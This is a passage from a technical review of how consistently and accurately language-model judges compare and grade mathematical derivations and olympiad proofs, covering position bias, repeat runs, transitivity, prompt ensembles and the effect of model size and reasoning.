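A judge's consistency on one kind of question is also a poor guide to its consistency on another. When the order was swapped, Llama 4 Scout kept its preference on 79% of MT-Bench pairs but only 12% of DevBench pairs, even though it gave the same DevBench verdict 98% of the time when the question was repeated. Claude 3 Haiku kept its preference on 57% of MT-Bench pairs and 23% of DevBench pairs. A judge tested on general questions could therefore behave quite differently on derivations.

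Shi and colleagues also measured which position a judge favours. Their score rescales r²/(r + p) − p²/(r + p) to run from −1 to 1, where r is the number of flips that favour the second answer and p is the number that favour the first. The expression simplifies to r − p, so the score is the share of pairs on which the judge leans to the second answer minus the share on which it leans to the first. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.88 on DevBench, so nearly all its flips favoured the second answer. Qwen 2.5 7B scored −0.45 on the same set, and nearly all its flips favoured the first. Qwen 2.5 72B was close to balanced on MT-Bench (−0.01) and leaned slightly to the second answer on DevBench (0.11).

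Four judges also chose the best of three answers, which is closer to best-of-n selection. Each answer appeared once in every position, and a judge counted as consistent only if it chose the same answer in all three orders. Moving from two answers to three lowered consistency from 76% to 68% for GPT-4o, from 82% to 67% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 62% to 55% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 70% to 34% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some drop is expected because three verdicts have to agree instead of two, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's is far larger than the others'.

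### How much depends on the gap in quality?

Shi and colleagues report that judges change their preference much more often when the two answers are close in quality, but part of this relationship follows automatically from how the study measured the difference in quality.

The study had no independent measure of quality, so its quality gap comes from the judges' own verdicts. Let W be the number of pairs that a model wins in both orders, L the number it loses in both orders, and T the number of remaining pairs, including those where the verdict flips. The model's win rate over n pairs is (W + T/2)/n, and the quality gap is the distance of this rate from one half. Since W + L + T = n, the gap equals |W − L|/2n. Position consistency is at least (W + L)/n, so it is always at least twice the gap. For example, a model with a win rate of 90% has a gap of 0.4, so position consistency must be at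 least 80%, however the judge behaves.

Still, the relationship is probably real, since Brocai and Becker found something similar using gaps they estimated separately. Its strength in Shi's data is hard to interpret, and the same caution applies to Shi's regression. Dropping the quality gap from that regression raised the unexplained variation in MT-Bench consistency by 25%, as did dropping the identity of the judge. Dropping the question category raised it by only about 2%, and dropping answer length by almost nothing.

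The small effect of category is mildly encouraging for applying these results to mathematics. But Vicuna 13B is a weak model by current standards, and many of its mathematical answers must have been easy to reject. Judges would presumably flip more often when comparing two competent derivations.

### Asking the same question again

Yagubyan had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini judge each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, GPT-4o mini departed from its most common verdict on a pair in 13.3% of runs, and GPT-4.1 mini did so in 13.9%. OpenAI has not published either model's size, so the comparison can't show whether size affects consistency.

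On the three mathematical tasks, GPT-4o mini departed from its usual verdict in 0%, 46% and 14% of runs, and GPT-4.1 mini in 18%, 0% and 42%. Both average 20%, somewhat above their overall rates, but they were least consistent on different problems. GPT-4o mini split almost evenly on the second problem, where GPT-4.1 mini never changed its verdict. Instability therefore depends on more than the problem, although three problems are far too few to estimate how unstable judges are on mathematics.

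These rates also include some order effects, because Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers across the 50 runs. A judge that always picked the first answer would therefore appear to choose at random. With the temperature (which controls how randomly a model chooses its words) set to zero, the average departure rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini, but GPT-4.1 mini still split evenly on one question. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to small computational differences between runs. Order effects may explain part of it, because they would also produce an even split, but the reported rates can't be used to separate the two causes.

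The random order also makes the paper's finding of position bias harder to interpret. On 21 of the 29 tasks, GPT-4o mini usually preferred "response A", which Yagubyan interprets as a preference for the first position. But "response A" was also the label for GPT-4o mini's own answer. If the labels stayed with the answers when their order changed, the judge preferred its own answers, either because they were better or because it favours its own work.

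The wording of the prompt also affected the verdicts. Yagubyan reworded the prompt without changing the decision it asked for and tried the new version on ten questions. The most common verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases, an effect that repeating a question under one prompt would not reveal.

#### How many repeats are enough?

A user can make verdicts more stable by asking several times and taking a majority vote. Yagubyan drew random subsets of the 50 runs and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single run matched it 86.6% of the time. It took about 3 runs to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%.

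The averages hide a large difference between easy and hard questions. On the 14 stable questions, 3 runs were enough for 95%. On the other 15, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. (The paper's abstract gives 15 runs as the number needed for 95% on high-variance questions, but its detailed results give that number for 90%.)

The hard questions require so many runs because a judge's verdicts on some of them are split almost evenly. If a judge departed from its usual verdict 23.6% of the time, the average for the hard group, the majority of just 5 runs would match that verdict 91% of the time. At the 46% rate of GPT-4o mini's worst mathematical problem, the majority of 15 runs would match only about 62% of the time, and the majority of 51 runs about 72%. On such a problem, even the 50-run verdict is an unreliable reference, and more runs mostly measure a very slight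 preference.

Two or three runs can still help find these problems. If a judge disagrees with itself in those runs, its preference is probably weak, and a stronger judge or an expert may be a better choice for that pair. The best direct evidence on repeat consistency at different model sizes comes from judges that grade single olympiad proofs, which the next section covers.

### Do a judge's preferences fit into a ranking?

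*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* introduces Sage, a test of consistency that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Its 650 questions come from an existing benchmark and from real conversations with chatbots. Mathematics is one of five categories and, judging by the reported averages, has about 120 questions.

Each question has six answers. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote one answer each. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so the answers are much closer in style and quality. The judge compares each of the 15 possible pairs in both orders and returns 30 verdicts per question, each naming a winner or a tie.

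The first measure, intra-pair instability, is the share of the 15 pairs on which the judge gives conflicting verdicts in the two orders. Without ties, this equals 100% minus position consistency. The second, weak total order violation, is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, which may include ties.

For example, suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in both orders. No ranking fits these verdicts. Reversing the preference between C and A gives the ranking A, B, C, but this changes two verdicts, one for each order, so the score is 2. Now suppose the judge prefers A to B and B to C in both orders, but picks whichever of A and C comes first. Only one verdict has to change to fit a ranking, so the score is 1 even though the preferences contain no cycle.

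Every pair with conflicting verdicts needs at least one change, so the second measure is always at least 15 times the first. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard questions, order conflicts alone require 0.250 × 15 = 3.75 of the 4.08 changes per question. The second measure therefore largely counts order flips again rather than testing logical coherence separately.

The table shows the first measure, as the share of pairs with conflicting verdicts. Lower is better.

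| Judge | Easy mathematics | Hard mathematics | Hard, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 45.0% | 53.9% | 68.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.9% | 71.2% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 12.3% | 33.7% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 9.8% | 25.6% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.0% | 65.3% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.7% | 29.2% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 14.6% | 21.4% | 46.0% |
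| GPT-5 Chat | 10.4% | 28.7% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.5% | 25.7% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.0% | 19.3% | 25.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, even the best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in their preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. That figure matches Gemini 2.5 Pro's result, but GPT-5 Chat was inconsistent on 43.6% of hard pairs. Both did better on mathematics than on the hard questions as a whole.

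Within the Qwen3 series, conflicts on hard mathematics fall with size, from 37.6% to 25.6%. The 30B model has only slightly fewer conflicts than the 4B model on these problems, and more across all subjects combined. One possible reason is that total parameter count overstates the 30B model's effective size. It uses only 3.3B of its parameters for each token, fewer than the 4B model, while the 235B model uses 22B. The 30B model's conflict rate also depends heavily on the prompt, and rose to 63.7% on hard mathematics when the model had to give a verdict without an explanation.

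In the older Qwen 2.5 series, the 7B model contradicts itself less often than the 3B model on easy mathematics but more often on hard mathematics, where its rate is 71.2%. A judge that picked at random among first, second and tie would contradict itself on two thirds of pairs, so the 7B model must systematically favor one position. Qwen3 4B, which is smaller but newer, has roughly half as many conflicts. In this comparison, model generation matters much more than size.

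These averages change little when a judge repeats the whole test. Over ten runs of Qwen3 4B, the standard deviation of its overall score was about 0.15 percentage points. But each score averages thousands of pairs, so individual verdicts could still vary considerably between runs.

Model size has no visible effect on contradictions other than order flips. On hard mathematics, after subtracting the verdict changes that order conflicts require, 0.61 changes per question remain for Qwen3 4B, 0.57 for the 30B model and 0.56 for the 235B model. Larger judges may still be more logical, because the count misses more contradictions for a judge with many flips. When a pair has conflicting verdicts, either one can be changed to fit the ranking. It would be fairer to compare judges only on pairs where they keep their preference.

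Some of the inconsistency may come from a judge changing its criteria between pairs. Having judges write one set of criteria per question and apply it to every pair reduced order conflicts by 16.1% and the ranking measure by 11.0%. The researchers also tested 20 graduate-level annotators, whose verdicts conflicted on 33.2% of hard pairs. Different people judged the two orders of each pair, so this figure measures disagreement between people and doesn't show that one person would change preference as often as a typical LLM judge.

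How serious these conflicts are for mathematics depends on whether the answers are correct. A flip between a correct derivation and a flawed one is an error, but a flip between two correct derivations may reflect only a weak preference about exposition. Pairs of correct derivations may be common, because Gemini 2.5 Flash probably solved many of the problems correctly more than once. Sage does not measure correctness, so its results cannot separate the two cases.

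### Cycles and broken ties by model size

Wang and colleagues measured transitivity on the 80 MT-Bench questions and 500 difficult queries from real users. They counted a group of four or five answers as inconsistent if the judge's preferences or ties within it violated transitivity at least once. Their results by model size pool all subjects, so they are weak evidence about mathematics in particular.

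Each judge compared every pair in both orders. The first rule records a tie whenever the two verdicts disagree. The second adds up the probabilities the judge gives to each outcome in the two orders and picks the outcome with the highest total. If a judge gives A a 90% chance of being better in one order and a 40% chance in the other, the result is a tie under the first rule and a win for A under the second. The last two columns show the share of verdicts that match human-checked labels.

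| Judge | Groups of four, ties | Groups of four, probabilities | Groups of five, ties | Groups of five, probabilities | Match, ties | Match, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.4% | 8.1% | 54.7% | 17.8% | 72.1% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3% | 3.8% | 37.0% | 8.5% | 75.7% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.2% | 1.9% | 15.2% | 4.4% | 80.4% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 2.8% | 24.3% | 6.0% | 78.7% | 81.5% |

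Larger Llama judges have fewer violations under both rules. The rates are high partly because a group of five contains ten sets of three answers, and a violation in any one of them counts against the whole group. If violations were independent, the rates for groups of four would mean that about 9% of three-answer sets contain a violation for the 3B judge and 2% for the 70B judge.

The choice of rule affects the number of violations about as much as the judge's size does. The 8B judge has fewer violations when probabilities are added than the 70B judge has when flips are recorded as ties. Many of the violations must therefore come from recording flips as ties. Suppose a judge flips between A and B and between B and C, but firmly prefers A to C. The tie rule records this as A equals B, B equals C and A beats C, which is a violation. A larger judge flips less often, so it produces fewer of these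 artificial ties, even if its underlying preferences are no more transitive.

Larger judges aren't always more consistent. Wang and colleagues report that Gemma 2 9B was less inconsistent than Gemma 2 27B, the pair whose order was reversed in the accuracy results on MATH. Training can also undo the benefit of size. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had violations in 44.6% of groups of four, more than twice the rate of the original. The researchers suggest that training focused on mathematics made the model lose its ability to judge. The questions were general, so the result doesn't show that the model would also be less consistent on derivations.

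### Why steady verdicts can still be wrong

Consistency measures can be used to identify some bad judges, but a perfect score doesn't show that a judge is good. A judge that called every pair a tie would score perfectly on both Sage measures.

Judges that change their preference less often tend to be more accurate. Across 13 judges, the rank correlation between order conflicts on Sage and errors on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with known correct answers, was 0.89. The correlation was 0.80 for errors on LLMBar, which includes answers designed to look better than they are. Part of this relationship is arithmetic. When exactly one answer is correct, a judge that flips after the order is swapped must be wrong once, so the error rate is at least half the flip rate. The judges also ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and general ability probably improves both scores. The correlation helps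 to screen out very poor judges but is weaker support for choosing between two good ones.

A low conflict rate can be misleading even on a single set of pairs. Claude 3 Haiku contradicted itself on 29.2% of the hard mathematical pairs, almost the same rate as GPT-5 Chat. Yet on the easy pairs, where the differences should be more obvious, its rate was 36.7%, by far the highest of the 13 judges. It may have called many of the similar answers in the hard pairs ties, which would reduce conflicts even if it understood the mathematics no better.

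Taking a majority vote over repeated runs reinforces the judge's usual verdict, so it improves accuracy only on pairs where that verdict is right. If a judge picks the correct derivation in only 30% of runs on some pair, the majority of 11 independent runs has only an 8% chance of being right.

Wang's results contain a milder example. With added probabilities, the 70B Llama judge had about half as many transitivity violations as the 8B judge, but the two matched the human-checked labels on those questions equally often.

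The contrast is much sharper on the formal proofs that Ulusan and colleagues assembled. Across all five types of flawed proof, Claude Opus 4.5 picked the valid proof in both orders on 56% of pairs, and Selene-1-70B did so on 44%. Based on these figures and the judges' accuracy on individual verdicts, position consistency works out to about 58% for Opus and 79% for Selene, so Selene looks like the better judge on consistency alone.

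But when Opus kept its preference, it was right about 97% of the time, compared with about 56% for Selene. A user could accept Opus's consistent verdicts and send the other 42% of pairs to an expert or a type checker. With Selene, the user would send only about 21% of pairs for checking, but roughly 44% of the accepted verdicts would be wrong.

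## How large a model does it take to check a full proof?

The best evidence on full proofs comes from judges that grade one proof at a time, so it applies to comparisons between two proofs only through their separate grades. On this evidence, open models with 20 to 122 billion parameters check olympiad proofs somewhat less accurately and much less consistently than frontier models (the strongest commercial models of their time). Better prompting removes much of the gap when the judge only has to decide whether a proof is correct. Grading proofs from 0 to 7 is harder, and even frontier models do it less well than experts.

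Naik and colleagues compared two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four open ones: GPT-OSS at 20B and 120B, and Qwen3.5 at 35B and 122B. The models judged proofs from IMO-GradingBench, ProofArena and ProofBench, all written by language models and graded by human experts. Where the experts gave marks from 0 to 7, the researchers counted only a 7 as correct, so a proof with one small slip counted as flawed. The judges saw no reference solution or marking scheme, and assessed each proof three times under each of three prompts.

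Averaged over collections and prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning effort. Each judge's accuracy on representative pairs of proofs would equal its balanced accuracy if ties counted as half right. GPT-OSS-20B scored higher than Qwen3.5-35B despite having fewer parameters. The top score may be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks, because experts agreed on only about 90.4% of correct-or-incorrect verdicts in the Open Proof Corpus, another collection of human-graded proofs.

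The models differ more clearly in how consistent they are across repeated runs. The smaller models were up to 25% less consistent than the frontier models, and even the most consistent of them, Qwen3.5-122B, trailed the least consistent frontier model by about 7.6%. Naik and colleagues suggest this is because frontier models receive more post-training, which tends to narrow the range of answers a model gives, but they didn't test this explanation.

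The choice of prompt can matter more than the choice of model. Of the three prompts tested, one gave few instructions, one used a rubric, and one required a strict step-by-step check. The strict prompt lowered the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 at high effort by 27.3%, more than twice the gap between the best and worst judges. It led judges to reject many correct proofs, perhaps because a judge that examines steps in isolation misses that a later step resolves an apparent problem. A drop of that size under one of the three prompts lowers a model's average by about 9 points, so the averages above partly reflect how well each model performed with an unsuitable prompt.

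### Why smaller judges accept flawed proofs

The smaller judges' extra errors come mostly from accepting flawed proofs. On average they did this 13.3 percentage points more often than the frontier models, while the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. Balanced accuracy gives each error rate half the weight, so the 13.3-point difference lowers it by less than 7 points. When a judge compares a correct proof with a flawed one, accepting the flawed proof usually produces a tie.

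Naik and colleagues read the judges' explanations and found two common failures. In the first, the judge repeats the flawed step and declares it valid. GPT-OSS-120B did this with a proof that combined inequalities in an invalid way. In the second, the judge repairs the proof without saying so. When another proof left out part of a case analysis, GPT-OSS-120B invented the missing justification and accepted the result.

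The flawed derivation from the first section, which went from (x + 3)(2 − x) = 4 to "x + 3 = 4 or 2 − x = 4", could trigger either failure. A judge might restate that one factor has to equal 4. A more able judge might notice that the factors always add up to 5, conclude that both solutions are right, and credit the derivation with an argument it doesn't contain. The second failure takes some mathematical skill, which suggests that lack of skill isn't the only problem.

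To test whether small judges can detect such errors at all, the researchers took 140 flawed and 60 correct proofs from IMO-GradingBench. GPT-5 Mini described the error in each flawed proof using a reference solution and grading guidelines, and the researchers checked 15 of these descriptions. They then had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, repeatedly rewrite a set of prompts to maximize the number of proofs in which at least one prompt led GPT-OSS-120B to the right error.

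The search produced 12 prompts that together exposed the errors in 137 of the 140 proofs. One of them uses the second failure by asking the judge to repair the proof and to reject it if it needs any repair. No single prompt found all of these errors. The strictest, which tells the judge to assume the proof is wrong, found 108.

The same prompts worked less well for Qwen3.5-35B, which detected errors in 90 of the 140 proofs, compared with 137 for GPT-OSS-20B. For both models, about 85% of the detected errors matched GPT-5 Mini's descriptions, or roughly 76 and 117 proofs respectively. The researchers conclude that small models can reliably identify errors if the prompts are varied enough. Their results support this well for the GPT-OSS models but not for Qwen3.5-35B.

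Requiring only one of 12 prompts to find an error is also a generous test, because a judge in actual use has to accept correct proofs too. If each prompt independently rejected 10% of correct proofs, 1 − 0.9¹² = 72% of correct proofs would be rejected by at least one prompt. Some of the real prompts had much higher false rejection rates, up to 37.3%.

### Twelve calls and a vote

The researchers therefore ran a second search for a set of prompts and a voting rule that would also let correct proofs through. The resulting ensemble calls the judge 12 times per proof. Five calls use the same general grading prompt. The other seven each use a different specialised prompt, such as one to check every theorem's conditions or one to compare what the proof establishes with what the problem requires. The ensemble accepts a proof if at least 8 of the 12 calls accept it, so even when all five general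 calls accept, at least three specialised ones must too.

Requiring eight votes counteracts a lenient judge. If each call accepted 85% of correct proofs and 40% of flawed ones, and the calls were independent, the ensemble would accept 98% of correct proofs and 6% of flawed ones. Real calls tend to make the same mistakes, so the benefit is smaller. On IMO-GradingBench, GPT-OSS-120B with the ensemble still accepted 14% of flawed proofs and rejected 14% of correct ones. If its verdicts on a correct proof and a flawed one were independent, it would rank the correct proof higher 74% of the time, tie the two 24% of the time and rank the flawed proof higher 2% of the time.

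Qwen3.5-35B improved the most. On ProofBench, its balanced accuracy rose from 75.5% to 85.2%, above both frontier models. Its repeat consistency rose from 76.8% to 92.0%, and the chance that any two runs agree rose from about 85% to 95%. The paper's abstract gives the largest accuracy gain as 9.1%, slightly less than the 9.7-point gain here, so that figure is probably an average over the collections.

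Only some of the mixed ensemble's added consistency comes from combining many calls. Naik and colleagues ran the best single prompt 12 times and took a vote, choosing the most favourable voting threshold after seeing the results. The vote was still less accurate and less consistent than the mixed ensemble. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt did no better than an ordinary prompt.

A little probability shows why varied prompts give steadier verdicts. If call i accepts a proof with probability pᵢ, and the calls vary independently from run to run, the variance of the number of acceptances is

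Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

For a given average, the number of acceptances varies most when all the pᵢ are equal, as they are when the prompts are identical. If a single prompt accepts a proof two thirds of the time, twelve calls give eight acceptances on average, which is right at the threshold. Three repeats of this twelve-call vote would all reach the same verdict only about 30% of the time. If instead eight different prompts always accept the proof and four always reject it, the average is still eight, but the verdict never changes.

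### Does this make frontier models unnecessary?

Naik and colleagues conclude that checking complex proofs doesn't require frontier models. Their results do show that an open model can match the accuracy of the frontier models they tested, which is useful for anyone who needs to run their own judge. The prompts found in the search with GPT-OSS-120B also carried over to the three other open models, so the gains aren't specific to that model.

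The study is much weaker evidence that size is unimportant. OpenAI and Google don't disclose the sizes of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also differ from the open models in training. The comparison is also uneven, because it tests an ensemble of 12 calls with tuned prompts against single calls to the frontier models with ready-made prompts. The frontier models might have improved with the ensemble too. Claude Code and GPT-5 Mini also helped design the ensemble, though that only has to be done once.

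The tuning may have inflated the final scores slightly. The 200 proofs used in the search came from IMO-GradingBench, and the researchers chose the final version using another 400 proofs whose origin the paper doesn't specify.

The most practical objection is that GPT-OSS-120B accepts more flawed proofs. On IMO-GradingBench, it accepted 14% of them with the ensemble, while GPT-5.2 at high effort accepted 5%. (An appendix mistakenly describes 14% as "well below" 5%.) GPT-OSS-120B rejected fewer correct proofs, so the two models differ less in balanced accuracy.

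The difference matters when most candidates are wrong, as they often are on hard problems. If 100 of 1,000 proofs were correct, GPT-OSS-120B with the ensemble would accept 86 correct proofs and 126 flawed ones at the rates above, so only 41% of its accepted proofs would be correct. GPT-5.2 would accept 45 flawed proofs. Even if it accepted just 70 of the correct ones, 61% of its accepted proofs would be correct, although its balanced accuracy would be lower (82.5% against 86%).

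### Giving a mark out of seven

Ospanov and colleagues set judges a harder task, which was to reproduce an expert's mark from 0 to 7. Their main measure is quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for marks on a scale:

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²/49

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of proofs to which the expert gave i and the judge gave j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if the judge's marks were shuffled at random among the proofs. Kappa is therefore 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the average squared error after shuffling. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Because the errors are squared, an error of six marks counts 36 times as much as an error of one.

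Suppose an expert gives four proofs the marks 0, 0, 7 and 7. Four imaginary judges would score as follows.

| Judge's marks | Average squared error | After shuffling | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 6, 6 | 1 | 18.5 | 0.95 |
| 3, 3, 7, 7 | 4.5 | 18.5 | 0.76 |
| 0, 7, 7, 7 | 12.25 | 24.5 | 0.50 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 0 |

The first judge does best despite never giving the exact mark, because its errors are small. The second marks bad proofs too high, which lowers its kappa, but it would rank every good proof above every bad one. Kappa can therefore understate how well a judge compares proofs. Kendall's tau is closer to a pairwise measure because it depends only on whether the judge and the expert put pairs of proofs in the same order. It runs from −1 for complete reversal to 1 for complete agreement.

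The table shows results on the 48 expert-graded solutions. Each judge marked every solution 16 times, and the scores use the average mark, rounded to a whole number. The average excess is how far the judge's marks exceed the expert's on average. Both tau and the average excess come from the setting with a reference solution and marking scheme.

| Judge | Kappa with reference | Kappa without | Tau | Average excess |
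|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.59 | −0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.57 | +0.44 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.53 | +0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.57 | +0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.53 | +1.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.48 | +1.33 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.46 | +1.50 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.37 | +1.83 |
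| Kimi K2.5 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.36 | +1.92 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.31 | – | 0.36 | +2.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.34 | +2.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.21 | +2.92 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.17 | +3.06 |

The two human experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76. No model reached 0.70, a standard that Ospanov and colleagues borrow from automated scoring in education, and the best kappa without a reference was 0.53. The gap between the experts and the best models is wider when measured by how often their grades were within one mark. The two experts were that close on 85% of solutions, while no model came within one mark of the expert grade on more than 73%.

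Rank doesn't follow size in this table. DeepSeek-V3.2 has a kappa of 0.65 with reasoning and 0.29 without it, though the number of parameters is the same. Qwen3.5-27B scores no better than the 9B version, and Kimi K2.5, with about a trillion parameters in total, is level with both. Gemini 2.5 Flash also beats the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 0.48 and 0.54 in two configurations. The judges rank in much the same order by tau as by kappa, so the weakest would also struggle to compare these proofs.

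Small differences in the table are unreliable. The 48 solutions cover only the six problems of one competition, the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, so a judge that misunderstands one problem can misgrade about eight solutions. Kappa also varies randomly between single runs, with a standard deviation of 0.07 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

#### When a marking scheme makes a judge worse

A reference solution and marking scheme helped most models, but Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-5 Mini and Kimi K2.5 all did worse with them. The clearest example is a solution to Problem 6 that the expert scored 0. Without the marking scheme, Kimi K2.5 called the solution's construction deeply flawed and scored it 0.69 on average over 16 attempts. With the scheme, it gave the solution full marks all 16 times.

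Ospanov and colleagues suggest that weak judges match phrases in the proof to items in the scheme. The scheme for Problem 6 awards points for defining a graph and for using Hall's theorem, a result about matchings. A wrong proof can mention both. Marking each item separately also hides the damage from an early error. If the graph is wrong, the later argument about it earns nothing, however well it reads. This dependence between steps is what makes derivations hard to judge. The researchers attribute the problem to small models, but Kimi K2.5's size suggests that something else is involved.

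The flawed solutions are correct reference solutions with errors inserted by hand, which probably makes this worse because they keep most of the structure and vocabulary of a correct solution. On ProofBench, where language models wrote the proofs and made their own mistakes, Qwen3.5-9B reached a kappa of 0.70 with a reference and 0.47 without one, while the 27B version reached 0.80 and 0.49. Kappa tends to be higher on collections with more very high and very low marks, but the 27B model's typical error was also smaller on ProofBench, at 1.8 marks compared with 2.9.

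The high kappas on ProofBench fit Naik's finding that fairly small models can check ordinary machine-written proofs reasonably well. But a pair made of a sound proof and a copy with one hidden flaw is more like Ospanov's solutions, which contain carefully planted errors, than Naik's, so the lower scores on Ospanov's solutions may be the better guide for such pairs.

#### Arguing for every mark

Having a judge grade the same solution repeatedly doesn't stop it from marking too generously. Gemini 3 Pro gave the same mark in all 16 attempts on 38 of the 48 solutions, and its marks were still 1.38 points too high on average after a majority vote. Ospanov and colleagues therefore had the judge write a defence of each possible mark from 0 to 7 for a solution, and then rate how convincing each defence was.

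Their method, MABGrader, spends its ratings where they are most useful. After trying every mark once, it repeatedly chooses the mark g with the largest value of

average rating of g + c√(2 ln t / N_g)

where t is the round, N_g is how often the method has already rated that mark, and c controls how much it explores. The first term favours marks with convincing defences, and the second gives rarely rated marks another chance. When marks tie for the best rating, the method chooses the lower one, which also counteracts generosity.

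Compared with a majority vote over 16 attempts, MABGrader raised kappa from 0.45 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.30 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was already the best, rose only from 0.64 to 0.66. Most of the improvement seems to come from making the judge defend every mark, since rating each defence five times (40 ratings in all) gave 0.56 for Qwen3.5-27B, almost the same as the 0.57 from MABGrader with 16.

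These results compare a frontier model with a smaller open one when both use the improved method, which Naik's study didn't do. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-27B shrank from 0.15 to 0.06. The comparison covers only one pair of models and 48 solutions, and the method needs a reference solution, which is often unavailable for new mathematics.

### Good averages from unreliable marks

A judge can rank models well even when many of its individual marks are wrong. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes ProofAutoGrader, a judge built by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and grading guidelines for each problem. It graded proofs by 14 models on 30 basic and 30 advanced olympiad problems. Its average mark for each model correlated with experts' average mark at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced problems.

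Averaging hides most of the errors on single proofs. Suppose a judge's marks are typically off by 2.5 points, and its errors are independent. Over 30 problems, the error in the average is about 2.5/√30 = 0.46 points, or 6.5% of full marks. The models' expert scores on the basic problems ranged from 11.9% to 89.0%, so an error of that size would barely change the ranking. A judge that overmarked every model by the same amount wouldn't lower the correlation. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, on 170 internal Google systems, possibly because many of them were closer in ability.

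LLM judges look less reliable when they are tested on single proofs. IMO-GradingBench, which Luong and colleagues also created, contains 1,000 proofs divided about equally among four categories: correct, almost correct, partial progress and incorrect. The judge sees only the problem and the proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model inside ProofAutoGrader, chose the right category for 44.3% of the proofs, where guessing would give about 25%. The best of five models, OpenAI's o3, reached 54.0%. The lack of a reference explains some of the difference from ProofAutoGrader's results, and the switch from averages to single proofs explains some of the rest.

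None of these three studies tests a judge released since the summer of 2026, so newer models may do better than these figures suggest. The older scores still help show which errors matter in a comparison. On the 840 solutions by the 14 models, ProofAutoGrader most often confused incorrect proofs with proofs that made partial progress, which does little harm when the other proof in a pair is fully correct.

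Other mistakes are more serious. In one solution, a model started from two inequalities, 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ 8(xyzt)^(1/4) and 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt, and concluded that 8(xyzt)^(1/4) ≥ xyzt. This doesn't follow, because two quantities can both be smaller than a third whichever of the two is larger. With x = 100 and y = z = t = 1, both premises hold, since 206 exceeds both 25.3 and 100, but the conclusion is false because 25.3 is less than 100. Luong and colleagues report that ProofAutoGrader often misses errors of this kind.

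ProofAutoGrader can also be too harsh on unfamiliar arguments. One original geometry solution left out an easily supplied condition in its key lemma. An expert gave it 6 out of 7, but ProofAutoGrader marked the whole solution wrong. If it compared that solution with a conventional one containing a hidden error like the inequality above, it could easily choose the worse proof.

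## Can more reasoning or special training make up for a smaller judge?

Reasoning and special training can each make up for a judge being several times smaller, although larger judges usually benefit from them too. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2's agreement with expert marks more than doubled when it reasoned before grading.

A model does a fixed amount of computing for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. If it has to give a verdict at once, it has little ability to work out one line of a derivation and use the result to check the next. Writing out its reasoning first lets it do this and multiplies the computing. By a common estimate, a model with M parameters needs about 2MT arithmetic operations to write T tokens, so a 7B judge that writes 2,000 tokens uses as many operations as a 70B judge that writes 200. Comparing two judges by size is therefore misleading if only one of them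 writes out its reasoning, as can happen in tests like Norman and colleagues', which suppressed reasoning in only some judges.

### The same judges with and without thinking

Qwen3 models can run with or without a "thinking" mode, in which they write out their reasoning at length before answering. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran three small Qwen3 models both ways on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs, one better and one worse. The table covers RewardBench's reasoning section, which mixes mathematics with programming. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and guessing gives 50%.

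| Judge | Without thinking | With thinking | Computing cost of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 51.5% | 70.3% | 4.28 times |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 65.8% | 86.9% | 2.89 times |
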